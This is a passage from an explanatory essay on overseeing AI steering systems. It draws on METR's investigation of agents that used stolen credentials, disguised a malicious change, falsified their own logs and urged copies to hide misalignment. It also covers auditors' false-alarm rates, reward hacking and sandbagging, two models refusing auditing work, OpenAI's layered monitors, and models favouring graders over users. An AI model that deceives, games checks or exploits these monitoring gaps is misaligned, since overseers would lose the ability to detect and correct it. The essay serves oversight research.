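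The investigators spot-checked findings by hand, which was difficult because a passage rarely made sense without a lot of context. Other checks depended less on the analysts' judgement. To test how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also compared their reconstructed times for individual actions with 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

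Some mistakes still went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects that more errors remain undetected. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad, because the other agents had approved the change. METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable,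 or may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

An overseer that reads a steering agent's reasons for an edit could easily make the same mistake, because the reasons will usually sound sensible. As a precaution, the overseer can judge the edit from the log and the target's behaviour before it sees the agent's explanation.

METR also couldn't rule out that its analysts had lied. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have detected one. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds the worry that models may favour copies of themselves. METR also thought that reading about agents colluding might encourage an analyst to collude. In its June evaluation of the same model, METR (2026) had noted incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of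 misalignment.

Some findings are much more reliable than others. A simple text search found nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, so the rough number of agents doesn't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The account of what the agents were thinking depends heavily on that judgement, because the analysts chose most of the passages that people read.

### Five thousand false alarms

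METR could say that its analysts were unreliable but not how often they were wrong. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports a pilot that measured the error rate for a simpler task. The pilot used transcripts of AI agents working on METR's test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson had GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each audit the transcripts, using a prompt close to the one METR had used in an earlier study, and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

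An auditor that flags more transcripts catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. When set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

These figures probably somewhat overstate how well the auditors would do in real use. Every auditor caught one reward-hacking case in which OpenAI's o3 changed the function that graded its work, but o3 had written in its reasoning that it was doing so. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so the 80% has the usual weakness of results from planted defects. A transcript counted as bad only if a human reviewer had recognised it as bad, so the scores can't cover misbehaviour that people miss too. Two other models,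 Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing, though Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked.

Even if we take the figures at face value, they cause trouble when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. An auditor that catches 80% of bad transcripts finds 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

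80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

A person who spent 15 minutes on each alarm would need about 1,270 hours to review them all, and would never see the 20 bad transcripts that the auditor missed.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The second conclusion needs a qualification. If F is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, the estimated share of bad ones is

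q = (F − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

In the example, F is 5.075% and the formula gives the right answer, 0.1%. But if the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% and people still used 5%, they would get about 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. For a behaviour present in 10% of transcripts, the same error would give an estimate of 10.1%. Small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate therefore have little effect on estimates of common misbehaviour but can badly distort estimates of rare misbehaviour.

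An auditor can still help people decide what to read first. A person with time for only 50 transcripts can read the 50 most suspicious, which is roughly how the human researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' test identified the saboteurs. A second auditor can also check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would pass on 64 real cases and about 250 false ones, so about a fifth of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two auditors together would miss 36 bad transcripts instead of 20, and the second check would help less if both tended to make the same mistakes.

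None of these alarms should trigger a drastic action by itself. It would be fine to rerun an edit's tests after every alarm, because a false alarm wastes only some computing time, but it would be disastrous to permanently change a model each time.

OpenAI now uses several filters in a row to monitor its own models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first consists of small classifiers that read a model's activations. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them to catch more problems. An AI reviewer examines what they flag, and an AI investigator looks more closely at anything the reviewer finds suspicious. For internal coding work and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewer. Elsewhere, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers let through. If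 the classifiers missed 20 bad transcripts, that sample would include at least one of them about 64% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it as bad.

### Approval by habit

Human responders are the last step in OpenAI's system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

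Eighteen minutes is quick for a person, but a model writing 50 tokens a second would produce 54,000 tokens in that time. A trained policy such as FSRL would have made a set of changes for each token, so people can only limit the policy beforehand, stop it or review what it did.

A steering agent that proposes one edit and waits for an answer gives people more time to think, but they don't always use it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise AI agents that write software. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues say the developers wanted efficient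 rather than perfect oversight.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the study is too small to show how common each habit is. But most participants used agents every day, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find the job harder. A doctor who approves edits to a medical model knows medicine but probably very little about activations, and so would be even more tempted to treat test results as a guarantee. Yet FSRL's larger adapter raised its target model's knowledge and truthfulness scores while ruining its replies.

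Repetition makes careful approval even harder. If 99 of every 100 proposed edits are sound, a doctor who approves them all without looking will be right 99% of the time. In a personal blog post, Voss cites a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers missed about 7% of targets in images when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare. Warning the observers beforehand didn't remove the effect. Reading a transcript isn't much like searching an image, but if the same 30% applied, a reviewer working through the 5,075 alarms would miss 24 of the 80 real cases, and only 56 of the original 100 would be found.

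The clinic could test its approvers the way it tests its AI systems, by mixing a few deliberately faulty edits into the proposals and making sure none reaches a patient. If the doctor approved 6 of 20 faulty edits, the clinic would learn that her approval was a much weaker safeguard than it looked. Seeing faults more often might also help her stay alert. The clinic could also ask her to make fewer decisions, so that she has time for each.

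### Evidence that could get harder to read

Overseers currently rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that reading this text is a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile.

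For a later report from the institute, *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight in general could get worse. Models might come to reason in internal states that nobody can read, or store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text. Models already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning, so the report lists risks that may not all happen.

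Reading activations is the natural fallback if written reasoning becomes less useful. Taylor and colleagues say that developers have begun to use simple activation probes in some products, but that more advanced methods aren't mature enough for broad use where safety is at stake. So the fallback might not be ready when people need it. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

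The same summary says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor writes that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but that faults the model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch. This matters for steering because an agent that honestly mistakes a risk detector for an age detector has no bad intention to write down, so its reasoning will look fine to a monitor searching for one.

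### What people can keep in their own hands

People can keep some control over an AI system without reading its reasoning or following every step of its work. They can set the objective, approve lasting edits, choose what to inspect, hold the logs and undo changes. None of these makes a steering system trustworthy, but they limit what it can do without anyone noticing.

Setting the objective includes saying what must stay the same. The doctor could record her prediction of the edit's effects before the agent starts, and ordinary software could prevent the agent from changing that record. Otherwise the agent could describe whatever it achieved as the goal.

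Human approval is most valuable for lasting changes. A National Law Review article on AI systems that help build their successors suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model may modify itself, and that they increase supervision as a system becomes more independent. A clinic could follow a similar rule by letting its agent make temporary adjustments within fixed limits but having a person approve every permanent edit. If that left three edits a week, the doctor could spend an hour on each and try the edited model on patients she had picked herself. A biased model would go on giving biased advice until she approved a permanent edit, but temporary steering could correct for the bias in the meantime.

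The same article recommends naming a senior person who is accountable for the system, as financial firms must do for their automated trading. That person would need the authority to pause the system and would have to understand it well enough to know when to do so. If they lacked that understanding, the clinic could hold someone responsible but would be little safer.

Re-examining a random sample of past edits also keeps people from depending on what an AI system selects for them. METR's investigators mostly read passages that their analysts had picked, which saves time but can mislead the investigators if the analysts pick poorly.

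Random sampling works only if the records are accurate. In about 7% of METR's transcripts, the agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out that agents had successfully altered records elsewhere. Logs of a steering system's work should therefore go immediately to a machine that neither the steering system nor its AI overseers can change. If the agent's vendor held the only copy, the clinic would also have to trust the vendor.

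Undoing an edit is simple if someone has kept the earlier model, but it gets harder as edits accumulate. If the agent has made ten permanent edits and the third turns out to be faulty, removing only that one would produce a model nobody has tested, because the agent chose the later seven for a model that contained it. It's safer to go back to the version before the third edit and test the later seven again. Undoing an edit also doesn't change the advice patients have already received. If the model advises 100 patients a day and the fault takes 30 days to discover, 3,000 people will have had advice from the faulty version. Using the new version for only 5% of patients in the first month would reduce that to 150.

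### Whose wishes the system serves

The question of who steers the steerers is also about whose wishes a steering system serves, because the people in charge may want different things. A doctor may want a medical model to give age less weight, while the hospital's managers want fewer operations and the developer wants fewer lawsuits. The patient wants good advice and probably doesn't know that anyone is adjusting the model.

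A steering system that served only the managers could pass every check described above. It could read the model correctly, make exactly the edit they asked for, keep an accurate log and reverse the change on request. Better technical oversight would make it serve them better. Protecting the patients would require rules about which objectives the managers may set, and someone who can find out what the managers asked for.

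Patients would be unlikely to discover it themselves, because steering leaves no instruction in the prompt. Even the AuditBench agent, which was looking for hidden behaviours, found them in only about a third of attempts when it could only chat. A patient who isn't looking would presumably do worse. The clinic could at least record who requested each edit and why, and let an outsider compare those requests with what the clinic tells patients.

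A steering system may also serve none of these people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them as reinforcement learning progresses, even over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A steering agent with this tendency would receive instructions from the doctor and the managers but pursue whatever had scored well in training.

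### Outside evaluators and the law

Outsiders need considerable access to find out which of these is happening. In its June evaluation, METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It argued that ordinary testing before release can't settle this, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, a process that could take weeks or months.

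OpenAI has given outsiders this kind of access several times in 2026, on different terms. The table includes the pilot that Apollo Research announced in November and a review of OpenAI's monitoring system, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Arrangement | Who took part | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Three researchers from METR and Redwood, for six days | A full report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information. The researchers could say whether it had removed anything important without a description |
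| Review of OpenAI's monitoring system | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, over three weeks | A broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the removals |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Six evaluators, for four months | Includes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work |

When evaluators have the right to describe the limits of their own work, readers can judge how much a reassuring report is worth. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood found several flaws. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Evaluators who work by invitation will also always feel some pressure not to be harsh. METR admits that, while drafting its incident report, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from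 inviting investigators in future. It says that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions.

Legal duties could reduce it, but few are in force yet in the United States. Tam writes in *United States*, a November 2026 survey, that the federal government relies mostly on voluntary safeguards and that Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would require independent audits. Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

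The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's rules apply to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which isn't much for a company of that size. A new state-backed research centre will evaluate advanced models independently.

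These laws leave large gaps for steering systems. A compliance audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company whose framework doesn't mention steering could plausibly pass without anyone testing its steering system. A clinic that used a steering agent on an open model would fall outside New York's definition. The EU AI Act calls for meaningful human control of high-risk systems, but Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that rules like this assume such control is feasible but don't specify what it looks like in practice.

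Audits also need consequences. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, as saying that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. It is still unsettled who would license and pay such auditors, and whether companies would have to fix the problems the auditors find.

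Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would require registered evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A faulty edit that gave thousands of patients worse advice wouldn't qualify. Unless another law applied, the clinic would have to decide whether to reverse the edit, and it could do so only if it had noticed the fault and kept the old model.
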